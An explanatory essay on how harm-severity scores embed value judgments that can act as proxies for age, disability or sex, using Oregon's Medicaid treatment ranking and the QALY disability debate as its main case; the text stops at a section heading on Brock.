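# Hidden value judgments in harm-severity scores that act as proxies for protected traits

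## What a harm-severity score contains and how it can stand in for a protected trait

A harm-severity score is a number for how bad an outcome is. Hospitals, regulators and technology companies use these scores to rank cases or guide what a system does, such as which patient gets the next liver or which post a moderator reads first. Anyone who tells a system to reduce harm needs such a score, because someone has to decide how much a broken leg counts against a lost job. The choices behind the score can cause disabled people, the old, the young, women or ethnic groups to be ranked lower without any mention of them, and many of those choices look purely technical.

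### Expected harm as a sum

The simplest calculation multiplies how likely a harm is by how bad it is. The European Union's AI Act pairs the same two things in its definition of risk, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*: the probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity. To cover a whole population, a designer adds up over everyone affected and everything that might happen to them:

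Expected harm = Σ (over people *i* and outcomes *o*) of p(*i*,*o*) × L(*i*,*o*) × w(*i*,*o*)

Here p is the probability that outcome *o* befalls person *i*, and L is the size of the loss in some unit, such as deaths, years of life or pounds. The harm weight, w, sets how much one kind of harm, or harm to one person, counts relative to another. Weights imply an exchange rate, the number of units of one harm that the score treats as equal to one unit of another. If a death has weight 50 and a serious injury has weight 1, fifty serious injuries count the same in the score as one death.

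A designer chooses what goes into L and what goes into w. The designer can set every weight to 1 and call the score neutral, even though the unit chosen for L then determines the whole ranking.

### Two hazards

Suppose a safety agency can remove only one of two hazards. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone exposed to it. One threatens ten retired people aged 75, who would otherwise live another 12 years. The other threatens six workers aged 40, who would otherwise live another 40 years and earn £40,000 a year until they retire at 65. Every harm weight is 1. The expected losses are these:

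| Loss counted | Ten retired people | Six workers | Hazard to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.1 | 0.06 | The one facing the retired people |
| Lost earnings | £0 | £60,000 | The one facing the workers |
| Years of life lost | 1.2 | 2.4 | The one facing the workers |
| Years of life lost in the next ten years | 1.0 | 0.6 | The one facing the retired people |

Counting deaths and counting lost earnings lead to opposite conclusions. The earnings score gives the retired people no value, so it would rank the death of one worker above the deaths of ten thousand of them, and it counts a worker on £20,000 half as much as one on £40,000. Although no one wrote a rule about age, the score varies with age because earnings stop at retirement. It also varies with disability, because many disabled people cannot take paid work or can work only some hours, and with sex, because women on average earn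 less than men and do more unpaid care.

The bottom two rows differ only in their time horizon, the period over which a score counts harms and benefits. Stopping at ten years discards thirty of each worker's forty remaining years but only two of each retired person's twelve, which reverses the ranking. A short horizon helps older people in this case, but it would hurt any group whose losses mostly come late.

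### The baseline

A loss is measured against an alternative, so the designer also has to specify that alternative. The usual answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls probably the most widely held. On this account, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Death therefore counts as a harm, even though the dead person feels nothing, because she loses the good years she would have had.

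*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a formula for expected harm. Let Y(d) be 1 if a person ends up well off under decision d and 0 if not. The expected harm of a decision d₁, relative to a baseline decision d₀, is the average of max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d₁)}. Taking the max prevents a benefit in one set of circumstances from cancelling harm in another. Someone must choose d₀ before the formula can be computed.

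Philosophers dispute whether harm should be measured by comparing what happened to the victim with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson describes a man who breaks your nose with his fist when someone else would otherwise have hit you with a baseball bat. On the counterfactual account the punch benefits you, which many people find plainly false. Adam Wingårdh makes a broader complaint in a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, there is usually no settled fact about how the victim would have fared, so a score's baseline reflects somebody's decision about what to compare with.

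*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends another account, comparison over time, on which harm is being worse off than before. It contrasts this with non-comparative accounts, on which harm is being badly off. The two kinds of account give different results for disability. A woman deaf from birth is no worse off than she was before, but a score that treats perfect hearing as the standard will record a loss for every year of her life.

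The choice of baseline can change which action scores as less harmful. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm as a shortfall from a default level of wellbeing (or from the outcome that another action would have brought, if that is lower). They imagine a doctor choosing between medication, which keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, and surgery, which restores full health (1) but kills the patient with some small probability. If that probability is 10 per cent and the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the condition for years and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.05, so medication is less harmful.

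Drug trials generally compare treated patients with a control or placebo group, not with patients who each received the best possible treatment, as Richens, Beard and Thompson point out in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default when doctors choose between treatments that work, because then a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The objection matters for any organization that rations care, because under that default refusing to treat a patient counts as zero harm and adds nothing to the total.

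### What the model predicts, and who does the rating

An automated score relies on a model built to predict a target variable, a measurable quantity that may differ from what the score's users care about. Passi and Barocas observed data scientists at work and found that choosing a target takes judgment and negotiation. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites their study in examining how language models handle the same choice. People tend to lose sight of this judgment once the target is chosen. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes "predictive reframing", in which analysts who estimate poverty from satellite images say they are predicting poverty when they are measuring it. They then focus on how accurately the model predicts its target, and much less on whether the target measures poverty.

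The philosopher Ricky Mouser makes a related argument about fairness measures in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, published on the Blog of the APA. Each measure counts some things and leaves out others, so choosing a measure decides moral trade-offs in advance. Researchers often choose one because it is already popular.

The weights also have to come from somebody's ratings. A sample of the public, a panel of doctors and a company's policy staff may give different numbers for the same injury, and an average hides the disagreement. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies each year of life by a weight for health, and those weights come from surveys of preferences. People who have never had a condition may therefore help set the weight for living with it.

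The last step is to add up the harms across people. Beckers and colleagues note that taking a plain sum means assuming one person's unit of harm is the same as another's. They compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. In the first, the 1,000 are chosen at random, and in the second, they are all poor African Americans. The totals are identical, but few people would feel the same about both policies.

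### Protected traits, proxies and the law

A protected trait is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected trait. For example, a loan applicant's high school may reveal race, and the length of an employee's paternity leave may reveal sex (Fagan, 2025, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*).

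Some proxies are deliberate. A company that wants to exclude an ethnic group can sort applicants by postal code, a practice that *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls "masking". Accidental proxies are probably more common, according to the same article, and they can arise even when the data are accurate. In Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, a system uses height to predict skill at basketball. Height does help predict skill, so the system scores men above women without recording anyone's sex.

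The law divides such cases into direct discrimination, which is treating people worse because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Lawyers in the United States call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that in European law indirect discrimination requires no intent to discriminate. Under the British Act, whoever applies the rule can defend it by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Act generally allows no such defence for direct discrimination, except when the trait is age. A separate provision covers unfavourable treatment of disabled people because of something that arises from their disability.

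If a British public body ranked hazards by lost earnings, it would apply the same rule to everyone but put retired people at a particular disadvantage. The outcome of a legal challenge would probably depend on whether the body could show the rule was proportionate. A disabled person might also argue that their low earnings arose from their disability.

The distinction between the two kinds matters because it determines whether a defence is available. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that where a proxy is inextricably linked to a protected trait, EU law may treat its use as direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified. US law is less settled. Fagan finds no clear legal test for proxies and suggests that, of two tools that predict equally well, the law should prefer the one whose variables reveal less about protected traits. Since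 an executive order of April 2025, federal agencies have been giving up disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. The Education Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules on race and national origin in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

### Three faults

Complaints that a score is biased often mix up faults that need different repairs.

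A harm-severity score can contain a wrong prediction. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical system trained mainly on young patients, 40 per cent of whom have high blood pressure, and then used on older patients, 90 per cent of whom do. What the system learned about treatment may not hold for the older patients. Checking its errors separately for each age group would expose the problem, and data from older patients could fix it.

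A score can also correctly predict the wrong quantity. Courts use risk tools that forecast re-arrest, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that re-arrest also reflects who reports crimes and which areas the police watch most closely. A tool could forecast re-arrest perfectly and still misjudge who commits crimes. Sometimes no one can observe the quantity that matters, as with crimes that never come to light. In other cases it could be measured, but nobody has done so. For example, a US health-care algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs, although a detailed assessment could have measured need. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) observes that an algorithm can satisfy the usual fairness checks while predicting the wrong thing.

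The remaining fault, if it is one, is that the score combines a correct prediction with a contested weight. Even if every forecast of age, earnings and survival for the two hazards were exact, the score that counts years of life would still favour the workers. People disagree about whether having forty years left gives someone a stronger claim to rescue than having twelve. An agency that responds to this complaint by commissioning a more accurate model will get the same ranking with less uncertainty.

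### Rival priorities

A few moral positions recur in arguments over contested weights. One is to choose the option with the greatest total benefit. Measured in years of life, that means protecting the six workers. This position is simple and counts a year of life equally whoever lives it, but it has consequences that most people reject. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill one healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Killing him would give the greater total benefit. Under their own measure it is forbidden, provided the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, because then only the passer-by is harmed. They also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If a moderate headache counts for anything at all, and harms are simply added up, then enough headaches outweigh one premature death.

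A second position gives priority to the worst off, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. Which group this favours depends on what is compared. Comparing years lived favours the workers, who have had 40 years to the retired people's 75, but the same principle can favour the retired people if they are sicker or poorer.

The third view is that people have equal claims to be saved, whatever their remaining years, health or income. On this view, each death is an equal loss. Many who hold it would protect the ten over the six, though some would draw lots to give each person the same chance.

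Beckers and colleagues try to protect groups while still summing harm. They propose adding a fixed penalty to a policy's total whenever the average harm to a group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that keeps every listed group within the margin ranks above any policy that does not. If every available policy puts one of the groups over the margin, the penalties cancel out and the ranking again depends only on the total harm. The designer also has to list the groups in advance, so an agency that keeps age and disability out of its model on principle cannot use the penalty to protect old or disabled people.

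## Oregon's ranking of Medicaid treatments, 1989 to 2027

Oregon is the only American state that uses a ranked list of treatments to decide what Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, covers. The commission that made the list published its method and survey results, so critics could trace a treatment's rank to the judgments that produced it. In 1992 federal officials objected to one of those judgments, about how bad it is to live with a disability. Oregon removed it but kept several others.

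### More people, fewer services

In 1987 Oregon's legislature had $21 million for social programmes that needed $48 million (Roggin, 1994, *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*). It stopped paying for soft-tissue transplants, which cost $1.1 million for about 11 patients a year, and spent the money on prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. That December the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. He died when fundraising had reached $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed.

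The public anger was about one child, but Medicaid also excluded most of the state's poor. In 1988 it covered only people earning less than 52 per cent of the federal poverty level, and more than 400,000 Oregonians had no insurance. A 1989 law, summarised in the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*, extended Medicaid to everyone up to the poverty level. To pay for this, the state would cover fewer services. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. The legislature would then fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

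### The 1990 formula

For its first list, in 1990, the commission ranked each pair by what a unit of benefit cost:

Priority ratio = C / (B × Y)

C is the cost of treatment, B is the expected gain in well-being and Y is the number of years the gain lasts. Treatments with the lowest ratio of C to B × Y went to the top of the list. To find B, panels of doctors estimated how likely a patient was to end up in each state of health, with and without treatment. Each state had a quality weight between 0 (death) and 1 (perfect health), and B was the average weight with treatment minus the average without. B × Y is therefore measured in QALYs, although the method's inventors called them "well-years".

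The weights followed the Quality of Well-Being scale, which the psychologist Robert Kaplan and his colleagues developed in California. The scale starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each symptom and for each limit on mobility, physical activity and social activity. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (congressional Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) gives the example of someone with a cough (−0.257) who spends most of the day in bed (−0.077) and can look after himself but not work (−0.061). His score for that day is 0.605.

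Kaplan's deductions came from interviews with 866 San Diego residents in the mid-1970s, and Oregon wanted its own. In early 1990 interviewers made about 4,500 calls and completed 1,001 interviews, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Respondents rated six limits on functioning and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining that each problem was permanent. The resulting deductions were −0.055 for wearing glasses, −0.455 for trouble with drugs or alcohol, and −0.560 for being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else.

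The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the benefit of treating painful periods. Without treatment, a patient has a 90 per cent chance of living with discharge and discomfort and a 10 per cent chance of sexual difficulties. With treatment, those chances fall to 20 and 5 per cent, and she has a 75 per cent chance of perfect health. Using women's weights, treatment raises the average health score from 0.698 to 0.926, a gain of 0.228. Men's weights produce a gain of 0.261, because men thought the symptoms were worse. Replacing the average weights with those of women, the people who can have the condition, would have lowered the treatment's priority by about ten lines on the list.

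Two of the weights that most affected disabled people may largely reflect the order of the questions. Interviewers first described someone who lived in a hospital or nursing home, was in bed or in a wheelchair that somebody else controlled, needed help to eat, and had blackouts or comas. They then removed one problem at a time. The weight for blackouts, 0.114, was only the improvement from removing them from an already miserable life. The wheelchair was the last problem left, so respondents compared it with perfect health, and its weight was the whole remaining drop. Kaplan's California respondents had deducted 0.407 for loss of consciousness and 0.077 for the same wheelchair item. The weights for using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control followed a similar pattern, at 0.060 in California and 0.373 in Oregon, where the figure was more than three times the weight for losing consciousness.

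### Capped teeth and burst appendixes

The list that came out of the formula embarrassed its makers. Roggin reports that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked above treatments for cystic fibrosis and AIDS. The physician David Hadorn published some of the underlying figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The last column but one follows from his numbers:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in well-being | Years it lasts | Cost per QALY | Rank |
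|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 | 372 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 | 376 |
| Removing an appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 | 377 |

Rounding probably explains why the first two ranks are reversed. An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, can kill the woman. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation. The caps would yield 33.6 QALYs shared among 105 people, and the operation would yield 34.1 for the woman whose life it saved. The formula scored these two benefits as nearly equal. This is the previous section's puzzle about headaches and premature death, with treatment prices included.

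Better data might have changed where particular items ranked, but Hadorn argued that a ranking by cost-effectiveness will keep conflicting with the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save anyone whose life is in danger, whatever else the money could buy. In *Unhealthy Rations* (The American Prospect, 1991), the health policy writer Bruce Vladeck attacked the formula for assuming that medicine exists only to cure disease and improve functioning. Medicaid spent more on nursing homes than on any other service. People in nursing homes mostly need looking after, and a formula that counts only improvement gives such care almost no value.

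### Categories and hand adjustments

The commission abandoned cost per QALY as the main way of ordering the list and started again with 17 broad categories of care. It had learned about public values from 47 community meetings, though attendees were 93 per cent white and 70 per cent college-educated. Commissioners scored each category from 1 to 10 on three criteria: value to society (weighted 40), whether it was essential to basic care (40) and value to the individual patient (20). Within each category, they ordered the pairs by net benefit, which they still calculated using the telephone survey.

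Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery ranked first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Saving someone who would be left disabled therefore ranked below saving someone who would recover fully, regardless of what the survey respondents had said about wheelchairs.

Then the commissioners moved condition-treatment pairs that looked out of place. Roggin reports that they shifted 40 per cent of the pairs by at least fifty places, considering public health, cost, how common the condition was and how well the treatment worked. An official from the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that these personal judgments had "overshadowed the initial net-benefit-based rankings". The final list had 709 pairs, and in June 1991 the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

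### The refusal of 3 August 1992

Oregon needed a waiver, which is federal permission to depart from Medicaid's usual rules, and applied for one in August 1991. Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, rejected the application eight days after most of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) took effect.

The department's analysis, HHS (1992), concluded that Oregon had based its list in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. It first criticized the telephone survey, because people without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do. Oregon's own commission had noticed this pattern in the answers. To show that the survey affected the ranking, HHS cited a test that set every survey value to 0.5. More than 120 services moved by at least 30 places, more than 50 moved by at least 50,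 and one moved by 161.

HHS also objected to the hand adjustments because the commissioners had considered "quality of life" and "ability to function", which HHS read as preferring people without disabilities. It singled out two lines as well. Oregon would pay for a liver transplant for cirrhosis (line 366) unless alcohol had caused the cirrhosis (line 690), and HHS saw no medical reason for the difference. The state would treat most very small babies but would not provide life support for those born before 23 weeks and weighing under 500 grams.

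Oregon could still consider cost and any neutral factor that did not have a "particular exclusionary effect" on disabled people. HHS took this standard from *Alexander v. Choate*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about Tennessee's decision to cut Medicaid's hospital coverage from 20 days a year to 14. According to Roggin, 27.4 per cent of disabled patients had needed more than 14 days, against 7.8 per cent of other patients. The Court allowed the cut because the same limit applied to everybody. An official could therefore ration care by a rule that affected disabled patients more than three times as often as others, provided the rule did not mention or measure disability.

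### Was the survey really the problem?

The test with 0.5 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because giving every state of health the same value removes the difference between a rash and paralysis along with the prejudice. Roggin records that the ethicist Alexander Capron made this objection at the time. The 120 services show how much the survey affected the ranking, but not how much of that effect was bias.

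In a narrower test, the Office of Technology Assessment recalculated the ranking as it stood before any hand adjustments, using only the weights of people who had lived with each problem. Forty-five pairs, or about 6 per cent, moved by ten lines or more. Six crossed the funding line, with three gaining coverage and three losing it.

Most of the pairs that moved went down. The ratings for needing a walker or wheelchair illustrate why. People who had never used one deducted 0.385, while people who had used one deducted 0.238. A treatment that gets a patient walking again is therefore worth 0.385 a year on the first group's ratings and 0.238 on the second's. Saving the life of someone who will need a wheelchair afterwards is worth 0.615 a year on the first group's ratings and 0.762 on the second's. The first group's greater pessimism about disability raised the priority of curing it and lowered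 the priority of keeping disabled people alive. HHS's objection applies only to the second effect, which critics of QALYs call double jeopardy.

That effect was also narrower than the phrase "value of a life" suggests. Oregon ranked condition-treatment pairs, not patients, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim as anyone else with appendicitis. The low weights disadvantaged people whose illness would itself leave them disabled even after treatment.

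Kaplan answered the refusal in *Value Judgment in the Oregon Medicaid Experiment* (1994). He argued that Oregon had been made to throw out the survey ratings, the best-supported of the four kinds of judgment behind its list. He had an interest in saying so, since the method was his, but the comparison is hard to dismiss. Researchers had shown that people give much the same ratings when asked again a few days later. More than half of Oregon's weights came within 20 per cent of California's, even though the surveys were about fifteen years apart and used different methods. The other three kinds of judgment were doctors' estimates of outcomes, commissioners' scores for categories and commissioners' rearrangement of the results. Nobody had put the commissioners' judgments through comparable checks.

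Some of this evidence supports Kaplan's scale more than Oregon's version of it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that 38 per cent of Oregon's respondents contradicted themselves, for instance by rating an earache as better than the best possible health. Half of those below the poverty line, the group the list was for, did so, compared with 37 per cent of people with higher incomes. Even the agreement with California was suspicious, because Californians had rated one day with a problem and Oregonians a lifetime with it, so their answers should have differed. The office advised against using the ratings until researchers had studied them further. The two wheelchair weights, which mattered most to the dispute, were six or seven times as large as Kaplan's.

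A reliable survey can still accurately record a prejudice. HHS argued that any method that deliberately rations care by linking disability with a lower quality of life conflicts with the ADA, whether or not the ratings are accurate. Even a perfect survey of disabled people would fail that test if they rated life with a disability even slightly lower. Kaplan showed that Oregon had lost its best-tested evidence, but not that the state was entitled to use it.

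### What was left when the survey had gone

In November 1992 the state submitted a revised list. The commission had dropped the survey, along with "quality of life" and "ability to function". It now ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by how well they made patients symptom-free again, then by cost. It also merged the two lines for liver transplants.

The new administration approved the waiver on 19 March 1993 but attached 29 conditions. One of them removed the return to a state without symptoms as a ranking criterion, because some disabled people can never reach such a state. The commission then ranked pairs by prevention of death, then by cost, and put any that were still tied in alphabetical order by diagnosis.

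This list no longer placed a lower value on life with a disability, but it also could not place a value on relieving one. A treatment that restored someone's ability to walk and a treatment that cleared up a rash both scored nothing for preventing death, so the cheaper one ranked higher unless the commissioners moved it. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), over 70 per cent of lines needed adjusting by hand under the old method. The commissioners were guided by what they took to be community values, such as preferring prevention to cure and giving weight to maternity care and family planning. The views of roughly a thousand members of the public were no longer part of the calculation, and the preferences of the eleven-person commission counted for more.

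A new formula took effect in 2008 and cut the hand adjustments to under 5 per cent:

Score = category weight × (sum of impact scores) × effectiveness × need for treatment

Every pair gets four impact scores: the effect on healthy life (0 to 10), the suffering the condition causes (0 to 5), effects on other people (0 to 5) and the vulnerability of the people who get it (0 to 5). Pairs in some categories also get a fifth, for preventing complications. Treating schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. Treating a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

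The category weights are the largest value judgments in this sum, and they are explicit. Maternity and newborn care has a weight of 100, prevention 95, contraception and sterilization 70, treatment of fatal conditions 40, and treatment of nonfatal ones 20. If the other scores are equal, a nonfatal condition needs twice the impact of a fatal one to tie with it. A vasectomy also has a higher weight than the removal of an appendix.

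Two of the impact scores concern groups directly. The vulnerability score adds points for conditions that affect people of certain racial or ethnic descent, or people with debilitating illnesses such as HIV disease. This deliberately gives priority to disadvantaged groups, which the 1990 formula did not do. The suffering score includes the effect on relatives who must care for someone with a lifelong disability. This helps move treatments for disabling conditions up the list, but partly by counting a disabled person as a burden on the family. Neither score comes from a survey or attracted nearly as much attention as the telephone ratings.

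### QALYs and Senate Bill 1508

Disability groups maintained that Oregon had never really stopped using QALYs. Disability Rights Oregon's *Oregon Passes Senate Bill 1508-A to Ban Quality-Adjusted Life-Years in Oregon* says the state had used a QALY formula for 30 years. It adds that officials deleted an explicit reference to QALYs from their cost-effectiveness framework in 2017 but kept relying on scores influenced by QALYs.

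The first part of this is hard to reconcile with the published methods, because neither the 1993 ranking nor the 2008 formula multiplies years of life by a quality weight. QALYs could still affect the ranking through the research that the commission read, since many cost-effectiveness studies report the cost per QALY. A commissioner who saw a poor figure in such a study might then give the treatment a lower benefit score, even though the definition of that score did not mention QALYs.

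The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1508*, passed in 2024 and in effect since 1 January 2025, closes both routes. It bars the health authority from considering a "quality of life in general measure", whether directly or through a source that relies on one. Gingerich (2024), the director of the commission that now runs the list, explained in the briefing *Changes to HERC statute* that members could still use a study if someone first removed the banned measures, and could still consider patients' own reports of their quality of life, such as whether a drug reduced their pain. So the law permits evidence that a treatment improved patients' lives but forbids measuring those improvements on the same scale as years of survival.

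One campaigner for the bill, the consumer advocate Paul Terdal, submitted the 1992 refusal as evidence. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, also reproduced a letter in which Sullivan predicted that disabled people would have sued Oregon if he had said yes. The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory* says that the bill also had support from outside disability groups. The insulin maker Eli Lilly backed it, citing a provision that capped what insurers could charge patients for insulin. The drug industry's trade group took no position on the bill, though it had pressed another Oregon board to avoid QALYs. Drug companies have a commercial reason to dislike QALYs, which buyers use to argue that a medicine costs too much. This helps explain the industry's involvement, but it does not make the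 disability groups wrong.

### The end of denial by rank

The ranking is now ending, for reasons that have little to do with QALYs. When federal officials renewed Oregon's waiver in 2022, they required the state to follow the ordinary Medicaid rules on covered services by 1 January 2027. According to a letter to legislators from the Oregon Health Authority (2026), federal officials confirmed in January 2026 that this meant the state could no longer refuse a treatment because it ranked below the funding line.

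*Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the authority's draft plan. In 2026 the state funded 470 of the list's 641 lines. Some of the unfunded treatments met Oregon's own definition of medical necessity, and the state had been refusing them only for lack of funds. From January it must cover these treatments if they fall within the service categories in its Medicaid plan. The commission will keep its list as guidance on when a treatment is medically necessary.

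The list has defenders, many of them in the organizations that run Medicaid care for the state. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List*, published by COHO, an association of those organizations, reports that six of the 11 members of a state work group voted to keep the list if the law allowed it. Jeanne Savage, the chief medical officer of one plan, credited the list with helping to bring insurance to 97 per cent of Oregonians, and feared that politicians would take over decisions from clinicians. She warned that without some way to limit benefits by evidence, the state might have to enrol fewer people or pay doctors less. Amy Burns of another plan said the list had held down costs and kept coverage the same across the state.

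Savage's warning repeats the reasoning of 1989, when the state cut services to avoid cutting people from coverage. There are signs that the list was no longer doing much to limit spending. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says the funding line has not moved since 2012, and Wilson's draft puts the cost of covering the extra treatments at about 0.7 per cent of what the state pays its plans. If that estimate is right, refusing care by rank was saving very little. However, some members of the work group doubted the state's projections and accused officials of failing to do "basic due diligence".

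A bill to align state law with the federal requirement failed in the 2026 session, so the authority went ahead under its existing powers. Its timetable set deadlines of 30 June for a phase-out plan and 1 October for the detailed amendments, which federal officials would have 90 days to review. As of mid-2026, the date of 1 January 2027 had not changed. Patients with fibromyalgia and tension headaches are among those due to gain cover. The package still excludes cosmetic treatment and treatment for infertility, which the commission ranked fifteenth of 17 categories in 1991.

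## The moral argument over whether QALYs discriminate against disabled people

The federal government rejected Oregon's plan on statutory grounds, which left open the moral question of whether it is unfair to give someone lower priority for life-saving treatment because she would live with a disability afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s.

Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, each of whom would then live another 40 years. One would be in full health, with a quality weight of 1. The other has a disability with a quality weight of 0.7. Saving the non-disabled patient yields 40 × 1 = 40 QALYs, and saving the disabled patient yields 40 × 0.7 = 28. A planner who wants as many QALYs as possible will save the non-disabled patient. She would be indifferent between saving seven non-disabled patients and saving ten with the disability.

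In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues defend QALYs by pointing out that the same weights favour disabled people when a treatment improves life without prolonging it. *QALY cases* (2015), a Pomona College course handout, gives the numbers for their examples. Karen is paraplegic and Lisa has a limp. Each has 40 years left and needs a treatment costing $10,000. Karen's would raise her quality weight from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 10 QALYs, while Lisa's would raise hers from 0.95 to 1, a gain of 2, so Karen comes first. The moral dispute is mostly about life-saving treatment. If two people with these conditions both need a heart transplant to survive, the paraplegic patient gains 20 QALYs and the patient with the limp gains 38, so the patient with the limp comes first.

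Quality weights can also fall below zero, for states the public rates as worse than being dead. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that extending a life in such a state counts as a loss, although people in these states usually consider their lives well worth living. At a weight of −0.1, keeping someone alive for 40 years would lower the total by 4 QALYs, even if the treatment were free.

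### Double jeopardy

The best-known objection comes from the British philosopher John Harris. In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), he accepted using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient, but not to choose between patients. Someone who would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort should get the treatment that offers the healthy year. But that preference does not mean she agrees that a stranger should get his healthy year while she dies and loses her three.

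Harris called the result double jeopardy. An accident leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and she is then denied life-saving treatment because her score is low. As he put it, "along come QALYs and finish her off!" He held that a life matters mainly to the person living it, so two patients who equally want to go on living have equal claims to treatment. He thought doctors should save as many lives as they can, not as many years, and should nearly always put saving life before improving it. If money ran short, he wanted governments to look for more in the rest of the national budget first, including defence.

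Alan Williams, an economist and one of the QALY's main developers, replied at the end of the same article. He wrote that a given improvement in health should have equal value whoever gets it, and that resources should go where they do the most good. Both men claimed to treat people equally, but Harris gave equal weight to each person, while Williams gave it to each unit of health improvement.

*Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) argues that Harris's refusal to count years makes postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month more important than giving a teenager scores of extra years. Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, blames the phrase "saving lives", since doctors can only extend lives, and some extensions are worth more than others. Harris allowed that a few more hours or days might not be worth having, but he left that judgment to the patient, so two 90-year-olds who wanted their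 month would still come first. This result is a strong reason to count years but a weaker reason to count quality, because the two patients in the opening example would both get 40 years.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Singer and his co-authors also answered the objection directly. They used the political philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment about what rules self-interested people would choose if they did not know their position in society. They concluded that such people would choose to save whoever had most to gain from surviving.

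Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* suggests that the argument works best as a calculation of expected benefit. In the opening example, someone behind the veil of ignorance has an even chance of being either patient. If the hospital always saves the non-disabled patient, she can expect 0.5 × 40 = 20 QALYs. If it tosses a coin, she can expect (0.25 × 40) + (0.25 × 28) = 17. If it always saves the disabled patient, she can expect 0.5 × 28 = 14.

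In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, Harris (1995) replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that people behind a veil of ignorance might choose something unjust, such as slavery. He also noted that Rawls expected them to pick the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. This does not obviously favor any rule, since one patient dies whichever they pick.

It does help once whole lives come into view, as John, Millum and Wasserman, in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, observe. Suppose both patients are 40 and one has been disabled since birth. At a weight of 0.7, their lifetime totals are these:

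| Patient saved | Non-disabled patient's lifetime QALYs | Disabled patient's lifetime QALYs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 80 | 28 | 54 |
| Disabled | 40 | 56 | 48 |

Saving the disabled patient lowers the average but raises the worse of the two lives from 28 QALYs to 40. A cautious person could reasonably prefer that. The veil of ignorance therefore supports maximising QALYs only for people who already think the average is what matters.

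### Brock's six ways

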